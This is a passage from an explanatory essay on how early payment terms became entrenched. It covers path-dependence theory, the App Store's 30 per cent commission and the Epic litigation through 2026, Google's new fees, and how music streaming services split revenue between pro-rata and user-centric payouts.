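# How early payment terms became entrenched in app stores, music streaming and search, and what that suggests for AI

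## How a payment term can outlast the reasons for it

A digital platform is a service that connects separate groups. An app store connects software developers with phone owners, a music streaming service connects recording artists with listeners, and a search engine connects publishers with readers. The company that runs the platform usually sets the payment terms between the groups, often while the service is small and nobody knows how large it will grow. Some of those first terms, including the 30 per cent commission in app stores and the pooled payouts of music streaming, lasted long after the market had changed. AI developers, publishers and artists are now negotiating first terms of their own. When does a payment term that a company chose early, with little thought, become hard to change?

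Economists have debated a similar question since the 1980s, mostly using keyboards, railways and video recorders as examples. Four expressions from that debate and from the platform business appear repeatedly below.

The **take rate** is the share of a transaction that a platform or other intermediary keeps. If a customer pays $10 for an app and the developer receives $8, the take rate is 20 per cent. A **network effect** exists when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. On a platform, the effect often runs between groups, because buyers and sellers attract each other. A **switching cost** is what a party loses by moving from one supplier, platform or contract form to another, such as retraining time, the expense of rewriting software or lost customers. A 20 per cent take rate may survive because sellers think it fair or because leaving would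 cost them more than paying it, and the two situations look much the same from outside.

**Path dependence** means that an outcome depends on early events, even after the reasons for them have gone. Puffert's survey of the research, *Path Dependence*, illustrates this with the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson knew that width from coal tramways near Newcastle, where it suited horse-drawn carts, and used it for the first modern railways. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but over half the world's routes still use Stephenson's because each new line had to connect with existing ones.

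### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how small early events can have large effects.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable to adopters as more people adopt it, either through network effects or because experience improves it. Arthur calls this increasing returns.

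Some small numbers show the consequence. Suppose that an adopter's preferred technology is worth 10 at the outset and the other is worth 8, and that every previous adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. An S-type then gets 10 plus the number of B's adopters from choosing B, and 8 plus the number of A's adopters from choosing A. Once A leads by three, even an S-type does better with A. The same holds in reverse for R-types and B. Now let three R-types and three S-types arrive in different orders:

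| Order of arrival | What they choose | Position after six |
|---|---|---|
| R, R, R, S, S, S | A, A, A, A, A, A | A has everyone |
| S, S, S, R, R, R | B, B, B, B, B, B | B has everyone |
| R, S, R, S, R, S | A, B, A, B, A, B | Even split |

In the top row, the fourth arrival, an S-type, gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so it chooses A even though it would otherwise have preferred B. The tastes and technologies are the same in all three rows.

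The even split does not last either. With random arrivals, A's lead rises and falls like a running tally of coin tosses until A or B is three ahead, which takes nine adopters on average with these numbers. From then on every newcomer chooses the leader, so the lead only grows. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could work out the odds, which are even here, but could not predict the winner. If R-types were more attached to A, so that B needed a lead of six to attract them, A would win two times in three.

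Lock-in also gets harder to undo. When A's lead first reaches three, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring the next S-type back to B. After six adoptions of A, the subsidy has to exceed 4, and the required subsidy rises with every further adopter. Arthur therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies, which work at the margin, do little once a market has tipped.

The better option does not always win. In a variant that Puffert reproduces, all adopters are alike. A is worth 10 to the earliest adopters and 1 more for every ten people who have joined. B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B is still worth only 4. The first hundred adopters get 1,450 in total, but would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

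These results rest on assumptions that Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), spells out. Adopters cannot wait, their payoffs do not depend on who comes later, and nobody owns either technology or can set its price. The last assumption fits platforms badly, because platforms have owners who can cut prices to win early users. But Arthur remarked that the most common real case matches none of his models. In that case, people adopt something because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and the equipment around them have adapted to it. This description fits a payment term better than the coin tosses do.

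### David's account of the keyboard

The economic historian Paul David gave Arthur's theory a good example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), where he asked why computer keyboards still use the letter arrangement of the 1870s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck neighbouring ones in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. Its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

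None of this made QWERTY dominant. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs had no typebars, so they avoided the jamming. Some of them used a keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, holds ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

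David traced the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned from the beginning on Remington's layout. Typewriters and typists' training were now worth more when they shared a layout. Each new QWERTY typist therefore lowered the cost of using QWERTY for everyone else. Retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David called these three factors technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment.

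The reasoning about machines also applies fairly well to payment terms. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'*, extended it to conventions and organisations. People coordinate without central direction when experience has given them matching expectations, and an organisation's information channels and codes resemble durable capital equipment. Royalty accounts and standard contracts are assets of this sort, since they are expensive to build and of little use unless the other side works with them too.

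### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

David also made the stronger claim that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". He cited the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s and wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it reportedly paid for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went looking for those experiments and concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

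Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason. After several national libraries failed to find a copy, they got one from a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation in a Vermont farmhouse. The Navy had measured a 75 per cent gain in speed for fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines, and a 28 per cent gain for eighteen others who took further QWERTY training. But it calculated the two gains differently. For the Dvorak group it compared the first test with the last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the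 Dvorak keyboard.

According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the better ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent. Puffert reports an estimate of about ten per cent by the ergonomist Donald Norman. Neither figure makes a strong case for retraining the world's typists, so the Dvorak half of David's story is weak. His explanation of how typing instruction tipped the market toward QWERTY has held up better, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed it.

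More recent work has also cast doubt on the idea that QWERTY was an accident. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports how often typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* on an early Remington would have used two neighbouring typebars in succession. In 145,000 words, this happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Sholes's layout therefore worked very well for early typewriters, though later machines did not have the problem it solved.

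After their work on the keyboard, Liebowitz and Margolis turned to the theory in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which sorts claims of path dependence into three degrees. To illustrate them, suppose a marketplace opened with a take rate of 20 per cent and still charges that rate fifteen years later.

- **First degree.** The early choice persists and nobody has lost by it. Perhaps 18 or 22 per cent would have worked equally well, and the founder liked round numbers.
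- **Second degree.** Another rate would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the start. People may regret the choice, yet it was efficient given what they knew, and changing it now may cost more than it would bring in.
- **Third degree.** A better and feasible arrangement exists, or existed at the time, and somebody knew or could have found out. The parties failed to adopt it anyway.

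They consider only the third degree a real market failure. It is an inefficiency that some specific arrangement could remove for less than the benefit, even counting the cost of administration. They call such an inefficiency "remediable," a word borrowed from the economist Oliver Williamson. Much persistence is not remediable in this sense. For example, a firm that keeps running an old machine because a new one would cost more than it saves is behaving sensibly.

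Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree cases to be rare because whoever would gain from a change has a reason to pay for it. In Arthur's variant, an owner of technology B could pay the first adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. Their historical example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American home market for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale there in 1977 with four hours of recording time against Betamax's two, and within months they were outselling it despite its early lead. Laboratory work also supports their view. In 2009 experiments described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product.

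David (2000) replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that his critics had mistaken the subject. He calls a process path dependent if the long-run distribution of its outcomes depends on its own history. He treats the efficiency of the outcome as a separate matter, which was never his main interest. Puffert adds that the three degrees of path dependence do not account for how gains are divided between winners and losers.

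That omission matters for payment terms because they mainly divide the gains. If the imaginary marketplace cut its rate from 20 to 15 per cent, five cents of every dollar would move from the platform to the sellers. Total wealth might hardly change. The platform would refuse the cut and the sellers would keep complaining, but this would not count as a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

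A payment rule can, however, block a large overall gain. British railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites a calculation by the historian Scott that larger wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways could not keep enough of the savings to make replacement worthwhile. After the Second World War the government nationalised both industries, and the small wagons soon disappeared. The overall gain is still uncertain, because Scott did not count the cost of changing the institutions.

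### Four conditions for entrenchment

Both sides of the dispute can accept that early choices persist. They disagree about whether persistence does harm, which is much harder to establish. It is therefore sensible to settle the question of persistence separately. A payment term counts as entrenched if it meets four conditions:

1. The term had an arbitrary or circumstantial origin. "Circumstantial" covers choices that were quite reasonable at the time, like Sholes's keyboard.
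2. The conditions that produced the term changed, for example because costs fell or the platform grew from a newcomer into a necessity.
3. The term stayed.
4. Attempts to alter it failed or took many years. Such attempts include rival offers, negotiation, lawsuits and legislation.

The fourth condition matters most, because without it any old and uncontroversial price would qualify. QWERTY meets all four conditions. The jamming typebars disappeared but the layout remained, and neither Dvorak's keyboard nor the seven improved layouts that inventors patented between 1909 and 1924 displaced it. The British coal wagons also meet all four. Betamax does not meet the third, because buyers abandoned it.

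QWERTY passes the test, but it would do so whether Dvorak's layout were forty per cent faster or no faster at all. Meeting the four conditions therefore does not show that the old term was worse than the alternative. To show that, one would have to estimate what each party would have received under a different term and subtract the cost of switching to it. David himself regarded such counterfactuals as a difficult part of the subject. A reform can also fail because it was a bad idea, and a lawsuit can drag on for years for reasons unrelated to the term's merits. Nor do the conditions identify why a term lasted. A take rate that has survived every challenge may have done so because of network effects, switching costs, or an owner with enough bargaining power to refuse changes.

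## The 30 per cent commission in app stores

When Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, the iPhone was a year old and the store offered about 500 apps. Developers could give their apps away or sell them, in which case Apple collected the customer's money, kept 30 per cent and passed on the rest. By 2021 the store had about two million apps, and 30 per cent was still the standard rate. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, has been fighting that rate in court since August 2020. Its lawsuits against Apple and Google forced both companies to disclose internal records, which provide unusually good evidence of how this payment term began.

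### Where the number came from

Apple already took a similar share of song sales on iTunes. For each 99-cent song, it paid major record companies 72 cents and independent ones 62 cents, according to *How Apple's 30% App Store Cut Became a Boon and a Headache*, a 2020 New York Times report carried by WRAL. Apple therefore kept about 27 per cent on songs from major companies and 37 per cent on songs from independent ones. The games company Valve had charged 30 per cent since the early 2000s on Steam, its download store for personal computers. Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo opened stores for their consoles in 2005 and 2006, and most of them took 30 per cent too.

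The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), written by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Epic's case, summarises Apple executives' testimony about how they chose the commission. Philip Schiller testified that Apple charged the same percentage as existing stores such as Steam. But Eddy Cue, who set the price with Steve Jobs, said there was no real app store to copy, so they looked at boxed software, which cost 40 to 50 per cent to distribute. A 30 per cent commission seemed a big enough reduction to excite developers. The judge found, and neither side disputed, that "Apple chose the 30% commission without regard to or analysis of the costs" of running the store. Phillip Shoemaker, a former App Store executive who joined in early 2009, told the Times that "30% was just kind of a no-brainer".

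The 30 per cent rate was reasonable in 2008. Developers no longer had to press discs or find shelf space, and Jobs said Apple's aim was to sell more iPhones. But in 2009 Apple let apps sell digital goods, such as game currency, after the download, and took 30 per cent of those sales too. In 2011 it did the same with subscriptions that renew automatically. It took no commission on physical goods or advertising, so most apps paid none.

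These extensions changed what the commission paid for. On a paid download, Apple found the customer and delivered the product. A player who buys game currency two years after downloading the game is mostly responding to the developer's work. In a presentation from 2019–20, Apple attributed 41 per cent of monthly billings to apps that customers had downloaded more than 180 days earlier, and conceded that developers drove this activity almost completely.

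Google announced its Android store in 2008 and Samsung opened one in 2009, and both still charged a standard 30 per cent at the time of the trial. Amazon's store also advertised 30 per cent but collected 18.1 per cent after negotiated discounts. Console makers often struck special deals with large developers too. Apple did this far less, so its published rate was closer to what a large game developer paid.

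Apple's executives did not regard 30 per cent as permanent. By 2011 they were asking whether competition from another platform or the web would force them to lower it, and Schiller described 20 or 25 per cent as competitive. In the same year, Cue proposed asking for 40 per cent from video services that signed up customers through Apple TV.

### How Apple protected the commission

A commission of this size gives developers a strong reason to sell elsewhere, but Apple made that difficult. iPhones would run only software with a certificate from Apple, and every developer's contract banned distribution outside the App Store. Apps that sold digital goods had to use Apple's payment system, called in-app purchase, which deducted the commission before the developer received any money. Apple also imposed an **anti-steering rule**, a platform rule that stops sellers from telling customers about cheaper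 ways to pay elsewhere. Apple's version banned any button, link or other "call to action" that led to a different checkout.

Spotify's experience, as the Times described it, shows how the rules worked together. In 2014 Spotify raised its monthly price to $13 for subscriptions through its iPhone app and kept it at $10 elsewhere. After Apple's 30 per cent, Spotify received $9.10 of the $13, still less than the $10 it got from a web subscriber before payment costs. A year later Apple started a rival music service at $10. Spotify then stopped selling subscriptions in its iPhone app, and Apple's rules prevented the app from telling people to subscribe on the website instead.

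Down Dog, a fitness app, sold cheaper subscriptions on the web. About 90 per cent of its Android customers bought there, compared with 50 per cent of its iPhone customers, whom Apple's anti-steering rule stopped it from directing to the lower price. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers took the gap as evidence that the rule artificially increased Apple's market power.

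Processing payments accounts for very little of the 30 per cent, as Apple paid outside processors one or two per cent. Epic argued that in-app payment was a separate product which Apple forced developers to buy, but the judge saw it as part of the system Apple uses to track sales and collect its commission. She also accepted that Apple could charge developers even if they used another checkout. This became important later, because it meant that opening up payments would not by itself remove the fee.

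### What the court found about margins and power

Epic's expert Ned Barnes calculated that the App Store's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was over 75 per cent in both 2018 and 2019. Apple objected that it kept no separate accounts for its divisions. The judge accepted Barnes's estimate because Apple's finance staff had prepared App Store accounts for executives with similar results. Their documents showed a margin above 72 per cent as early as 2013. She found Barnes's comparison with the much lower margins of eBay, Etsy and other online marketplaces less persuasive, because those businesses do not depend on the same kind of digital sales.

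Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Apple had considerable market power, but that Epic had not proved it was an illegal monopolist, despite its high margin. She defined the market as mobile game transactions worldwide, excluding China, and put Apple's share above 55 per cent. Among other gaps in Epic's case, the evidence on barriers to new competitors was mixed, because network effects made entry hard but game streaming and games that run on several devices were making it easier. Epic also failed to prove that switching costs locked in iPhone owners. Cue had asked in a 2013 email who would buy a Samsung phone after paying for apps and films from Apple, but the judge thought any business would try to keep its customers.

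Apple's best argument about the price was that it had charged 30 per cent from the first day, when it could not have had a monopoly, so the rate could not be a monopoly price. The judge answered that the store was so new in 2008 that competition had not really tested the rate, and that Apple's executives had doubted it would last. She called the rate a "historic gamble" that had proved extremely profitable, and said that "nothing other than legal action seems to motivate Apple to reconsider pricing". Apple also said the fee paid for its intellectual property, but it had never worked out what that property was worth to developers.

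### Reform, from 2016 to 2026

That remark was slightly too strong. In 2016 Apple reduced its share of a subscription to 15 per cent after the first year, and the judge herself linked this to several large developers' decisions to stop selling subscriptions inside their iPhone apps. In late 2020 Apple also cut the rate to 15 per cent for developers earning less than $1 million a year. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Schiller attributed this cut partly to the pandemic and partly to the lawsuits and criticism. Google quickly made a similar cut.

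Neither reduction helped large game companies much. Games produced about 70 per cent of the App Store's revenue, almost all of it from one-off purchases rather than subscriptions. In August 2020 Epic deliberately breached its contracts with Apple and Google by adding its own checkout to Fortnite, with a 20 per cent discount. Both companies removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued them.

In September 2021 the judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims against Apple but ruled that the anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law. Her injunction barred Apple from prohibiting buttons and links to other ways of paying, but did not mention commissions. Appeals delayed the injunction until 17 January 2024, the day after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

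On 16 January, a day before the injunction took effect, Apple announced that developers could add links, but that it would take 27 per cent of anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. The rate would be 12 per cent for small developers and renewed subscriptions. According to the appeals court's opinion, which appears in the appendix to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Apple had considered one plan with no commission and tight restrictions on links, and another with a 27 per cent commission and few restrictions. It combined the 27 per cent commission with the tight restrictions.

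The 27 per cent commission was the old 30 per cent less 3 points for payment costs. Apple's own analysis had found that this discount was too small to persuade many developers to switch. Outside processing would cost them more than 3 per cent, so a linked sale would cost them more in total than an ordinary one. Apple also studied how many customers would give up on the way to an outside website, which it called "breakage", and worked out the point at which a developer would lose money by linking. It then allowed only plain links in five fixed wordings and kept them off the pages where customers normally buy. It also showed customers a warning screen before the website opened, and employees had discussed how to make the warning "scarier".

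In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court. She banned any commission on linked purchases and referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation. Her ruling described the 30 per cent rate as a historic relic.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a permanent ban on commissions went too far. It suggested that Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to handle the links, plus some compensation for intellectual property that linked purchases directly use. Apple could not include the cost of its security and privacy features, and could charge nothing until the district court approved a fee. Apple therefore has to relate its price for linked purchases to its costs, which it did not do in 2008.

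On 13 August 2026, Apple proposed a commission on purchases made through links in apps. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), Apple asked for a standard rate of 15 per cent, with 10 per cent on subscription renewals and in its partner programmes, and 5 per cent from small developers. Epic replied that Apple's own figures supported a fee of zero. The two companies are still arguing over which documents Apple must hand over, so the court has not set a rate, and linked purchases in the United States remain free of commission. Apps must still offer in-app purchase alongside any links.

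The Supreme Court has agreed to review the contempt finding and will hear argument on 11 January 2027. The justices will decide only whether a judge can punish a company for violating the spirit of an injunction whose text never mentioned the conduct, not whether the fee is fair. Apple argues that contempt requires an explicit prohibition. Epic filed its reply on 13 November 2026, and 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft have since backed it (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The court will probably rule by the middle of 2027. If Epic wins, the district court will set a fee based on costs. If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links, but it will have more room to bring back something like the 27 per cent charge.

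### Google's new fees

In Epic's case against Google, a jury found in December 2023 that Google held an illegal monopoly over app distribution and billing on Android, even though Android users, unlike most iPhone owners, can install apps from outside the official store. An important difference from the Apple case was that the jury treated Android apps as a market of their own, whereas Gonzalez Rogers had refused to do the same for iPhone apps. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to admit rival app stores and stop requiring its own billing system. The Ninth Circuit upheld his order in July 2025, and the Supreme Court dismissed Google's petition in 2026 without ruling on it.

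Google announced new fees on 4 March 2026 and introduced them in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area on 30 June. According to Google, developers pay a service fee on every digital sale, plus 5 per cent if the customer pays through Google's billing system. The service fee on one-off purchases is 20 per cent for a "new install", meaning the customer first installed or updated the app from Google's store on or after 30 June, and 25 per cent for an "existing install". The service fee is 10 per cent on subscriptions and on each developer's first $1 million of annual earnings. Developers who join Google's quality programmes, open in these regions since 30 September, pay 5 percentage points less on one-off purchases.

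### What a $100 purchase costs the developer

The table shows the charges on a $100 digital purchase in the United States. Where the developer arranges its own payments, the figures include an assumed card-processing fee of $3.20, based on a common price of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. Apple's and Google's billing charges already include processing.

| Where the customer pays | Platform takes | Outside processing | Developer keeps |
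|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple, in-app purchase** | | | |
| Standard rate | $30 | – | $70.00 |
| Small developer, or subscription after the first year | $15 | – | $85.00 |
| **Apple, web link** | | | |
| January 2024 to April 2025, standard | $27 | $3.20 | $69.80 |
| Now | $0 | $3.20 | $96.80 |
| Apple's proposal, standard | $15 | $3.20 | $81.80 |
| Apple's proposal, renewals and partner programmes | $10 | $3.20 | $86.80 |
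| Apple's proposal, small developer | $5 | $3.20 | $91.80 |
| **Google, one-off purchase, standard rate** | | | |
| Existing install, Google's billing | $25 + $5 | – | $70.00 |
| Existing install, developer's billing | $25 | $3.20 | $71.80 |
| Existing install, web link | $20 | $3.20 | $76.80 |
| New install, Google's billing | $20 + $5 | – | $75.00 |
| New install, developer's billing or web link | $20 | $3.20 | $76.80 |
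| **Google, subscription or first $1 million** | | | |
| Google's billing | $10 + $5 | – | $85.00 |

Developers that still give up $30 are typically large game companies. On the iPhone, they do so whenever a customer uses in-app purchase, the quickest way to pay. On Android, they do so when a customer who had the game before 30 June 2026 uses Google's billing. The reform has changed nothing for those customers, and Google's fee schedule sets no date after which existing installs count as new. If Android users resemble the iPhone users in Apple's presentation, at least two fifths of billings still came from existing installs five months after the launch. The previous fees apply in most other countries until 30 September 2027.

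Using an outside processor saves less than the table suggests, because the fixed 30 cents takes a larger share of a small purchase. At the assumed card price, Google's 5 per cent billing fee is cheaper on anything under about $14. The average game transaction on the App Store was $9.65, according to the trial evidence, so many sellers would pay more if they left Google's billing. Apple's 3 per cent discount in 2024 would have covered the assumed processing cost only on purchases above $300. Large developers can negotiate lower card prices, but small ones often cannot.

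### Would competition lower the rate?

The 30 per cent rate largely meets the four conditions for entrenchment. Apple copied it from other shops without studying its own costs. The store then grew from 500 apps into something most app businesses cannot do without, and the rate remained standard despite a decade of complaints and litigation. The third condition holds less fully than it did in 2019, because small developers, older subscriptions and purchases through web links in the United States are no longer charged the full rate. The 30 per cent rate remains standard for one-off digital sales by large developers.

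A rate can be entrenched without being too high. The best evidence that 30 per cent is too high comes from personal computers, where several stores can operate on the same machine. Steam charged 30 per cent for about fifteen years. In 2018, shortly before Epic opened a store that charged 12 per cent, Steam cut its rate to as little as 20 per cent for its best-selling games. Microsoft later announced a cut from 30 to 12 per cent on Windows. Steam gave its discount to the biggest sellers, who could most easily leave, while Apple gave its discount to the smallest. A 12 per cent rate may not be sustainable, though. Epic told the Times that its store made a profit of 5 to 7 per cent, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the store was losing money.

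China's app stores suggest that competition does not always push commissions down. Google's store does not operate there, and Android phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi run competing stores, yet these charge about 50 per cent on games, more than Apple does. Epic's economist David Evans had cited China's more than 60 Android stores as an example of open distribution, though Gonzalez Rogers did not consider that market comparable enough.

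A likely explanation is that these stores compete more for phone buyers than for developers. Each comes preinstalled on one maker's phones, so a developer who wants to reach Huawei owners gains little from a lower commission on Xiaomi's store. On a personal computer, by contrast, Steam and Epic can offer the same game to the same customer. The Chinese example therefore weakens the idea that 30 per cent survives only through habit, because a platform with exclusive access to its users might choose 30 per cent or more today. It gives less support to the idea that 30 per cent is a fair price, because the Chinese rate may have its own arbitrary origin.

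In some economic models, a lower commission can even hurt consumers. The reasoning starts with how a developer sets its price. Suppose a game company can sell 120 digital costumes at $8, 100 at $10 or 75 at $12, and each additional costume costs nothing to supply. The table shows the company's profit under two commissions, first for the costumes and then for a product that costs $3 a unit to supply, as a service that owes royalties might.

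| Price | Units sold | No unit cost, 30% | No unit cost, 10% | $3 unit cost, 30% | $3 unit cost, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 120 | $672 | $864 | $312 | $504 |
| $10 | 100 | **$700** | **$900** | $400 | **$600** |
| $12 | 75 | $630 | $810 | **$405** | $585 |

When a product has no unit cost, a percentage commission reduces profit by the same proportion at every price, so the best price is $10 under either commission. Cutting the commission raises the company's profit but doesn't change what customers pay. When there is a unit cost, the cut lowers the best price from $12 to $10. Game currency resembles the first case and music subscriptions the second.

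If a phone buyer will spend $300 in apps, a 30 per cent commission brings the phone maker $90 and a 10 per cent commission brings it $30. Where phone makers compete hard for buyers, they may use this income to lower phone prices, as they could with Google's payments for default search. Cutting the commission from 30 to 10 per cent would then raise the price of the phone by up to $60. People who buy nothing in apps would pay more for the phone and get no saving in return, and 81 per cent of Apple accounts spent nothing in the third quarter of 2017. Richard Schmalensee, an economist who testified for Apple, argued more generally that a platform serving two groups often charges one a high price to attract the other.

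These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for Apple. Developers who keep more money may make better games, which would benefit players even if prices stayed the same. Apple may also keep its commission as profit instead of lowering the price of the iPhone. One Apple document in the trial record showed higher app prices where Apple charged 30 per cent than where it charged 15, so developers seem to pass on part of the fee. The judge found that Apple's restrictions had raised costs for developers, but she called the evidence on consumer prices mixed and left that question open. She also criticised both sides for not properly addressing how Apple's paying apps subsidise the free ones. The trial evidence cannot settle whether a lower commission would leave iPhone buyers better off without an estimate of how much of that subsidy reaches them.

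## How music streaming services divide their revenue

Music streaming services keep about the same share of customers' money as app stores do. Spotify, the largest, pays roughly 70 per cent of its revenue to the owners of music rights, according to ArtistDirect's *Spotify Celebrates 18 Years in the UK, Payouts Reach Record Levels* (2026). The longest argument has been over how to divide that 70 per cent. Someone who buys an app pays a particular developer, but a music subscriber pays one monthly fee for a whole catalogue, so the service needs a rule for dividing that fee among artists. Most services still use a rule from the early days of streaming, when few listeners paid.

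### Who owns the rights

A track has two copyrights. One covers the recording and usually belongs to a record label. The other covers the song (its words and music) and usually belongs to a music publisher acting for the songwriter. When somebody streams Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You", the service owes money to Houston's label for the recording and to the publisher of Dolly Parton, who wrote the song.

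Streaming services negotiate the price of recordings with the labels, while in the United States a public body sets some of the royalties for songs. According to the *Music and streaming final report* (2022) by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), songs' share of streaming revenue rose from 8 per cent in 2008 to 15 per cent in 2021, but recordings still took over half. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the CMA traced the gap between the two shares partly to the cost of distributing physical records, which labels used to bear, and partly to "licensing negotiation friction", which kept the split from adjusting quickly once that cost fell.

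Universal, Sony and Warner dominate recorded music, and together they held over 70 per cent of British streams when the CMA studied the market. In 2017 these three and Merlin, an agency that negotiates for many independent labels, supplied more than 85 per cent of streams on Spotify. A new service could hardly open without their music, so they had a strong bargaining position when Spotify wanted its first licences.

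### The 2011 contract between Sony and Spotify

In May 2015 The Verge published the contract that Sony Music had signed with Spotify in 2011, the year Spotify launched in the United States. Cooke (2015), in *Sony's 2011 Spotify contract leaks*, was surprised that no such contract had leaked before, given how many people wanted to know what the labels had agreed to. The Verge later took the document down, but its main terms were already public.

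The basic royalty was 60 per cent of Spotify's revenue multiplied by Sony's share of all streams. If Spotify took in $10 million in a month and Sony's recordings accounted for a quarter of the streams, Sony earned $1.5 million. The contract also set minimum payments, which protected Sony if Spotify gave too much music away or priced its subscriptions too low. Services like percentages because the royalty bill rises and falls with their income. Spotify (2017) argued for percentages before the American board that sets song royalties, saying they are efficient and give services and copyright owners the same incentives.

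Sony also received advances of up to $42.5 million over the life of the contract. An **advance** is a payment the service makes before the music has earned it, then deducts from royalties as they fall due. For example, if Spotify advances $10 million for a year and Sony's royalties come to $13 million, Spotify pays the other $3 million. If the royalties come to $7 million, Sony keeps the extra $3 million, although no recording earned it. Artists' managers wanted to know what happened to this surplus, because artists' contracts normally entitle them to a share of the income from particular recordings. According to The Music Network, Sony replied that it did share such money with artists, even when it could not match the payment to individual tracks.

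Spotify also gave Sony $9 million worth of advertising space. A lawsuit over recordings by American Idol performers alleged that Sony had accepted advertisements instead of market-rate royalties, which it would have had to share with the artists. Fortune (2015) stressed that this was unproven.

The **most-favoured-nation clause** in Sony's contract with Spotify drew the most attention. Such a clause entitles one party to terms at least as good as any rival receives. Sony's covered its annual advances, according to GW Law (2015), so if Spotify offered another label a better deal on advances, it had to improve Sony's too. The prospectus that Spotify issued before its 2018 stock market listing describes these clauses as a general feature of its licences with the three major labels and Merlin, covering "certain material contract terms". The licences usually lasted two years and did not renew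 automatically. Spotify estimated that it had promised €1.7 billion in future minimum payments under its licences.

The labels also owned part of Spotify. Sony held an estimated 5 per cent in 2015, according to Fortune. By 2021 Universal held 3.5 per cent and Sony 2.9 per cent, according to Competition Policy International (2021), while Warner's owner held part of Deezer, a French rival. These stakes gave the labels a second way to profit from streaming that was not tied to stream counts. They were too small to explain much about how the labels negotiated, since a company with 3 per cent of Spotify would gain far more from a higher royalty than from a higher share price.

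Sony and Spotify signed a new *Digital Distribution Agreement* in 2017, which Spotify later filed with the American securities regulator. Many figures in the filed version are blacked out. The agreement let Sony inspect the company's accounts and usage logs to check Spotify's payments, but Spotify could not show payment data to Sony's artists or their managers unless Sony agreed in writing or the contract specifically allowed it.

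Each label signed its own contract to be paid according to its share of all streams. Together these contracts have the same effect as putting all the money in a common pool, although no document ever established one.

### Two ways of dividing the same fees

Under a **pro-rata payout**, all revenue goes into one pool, which the service divides by each recording's share of total streams. Under a **user-centric payout**, the service divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. The formulas for what an artist's recordings earn are:

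- **Pro-rata:** total pool × (the artist's streams ÷ all streams on the service).
- **User-centric:** for each subscriber, that subscriber's contribution × (the subscriber's streams of the artist ÷ all the subscriber's streams), added up over all subscribers.

A service with two subscribers shows the difference. Each pays $10 a month, and $6 of that goes to recordings, which matches the 60 per cent rate in Sony's contract. The heavy listener plays 900 tracks a month, three quarters of them by artist A. The light listener plays 100 tracks a month, three quarters of them by artist B.

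| | Artist A | Artist B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams by the heavy listener | 675 | 225 | 900 |
| Streams by the light listener | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Pro-rata payout | $8.40 | $3.60 | $12.00 |
| User-centric payout | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |

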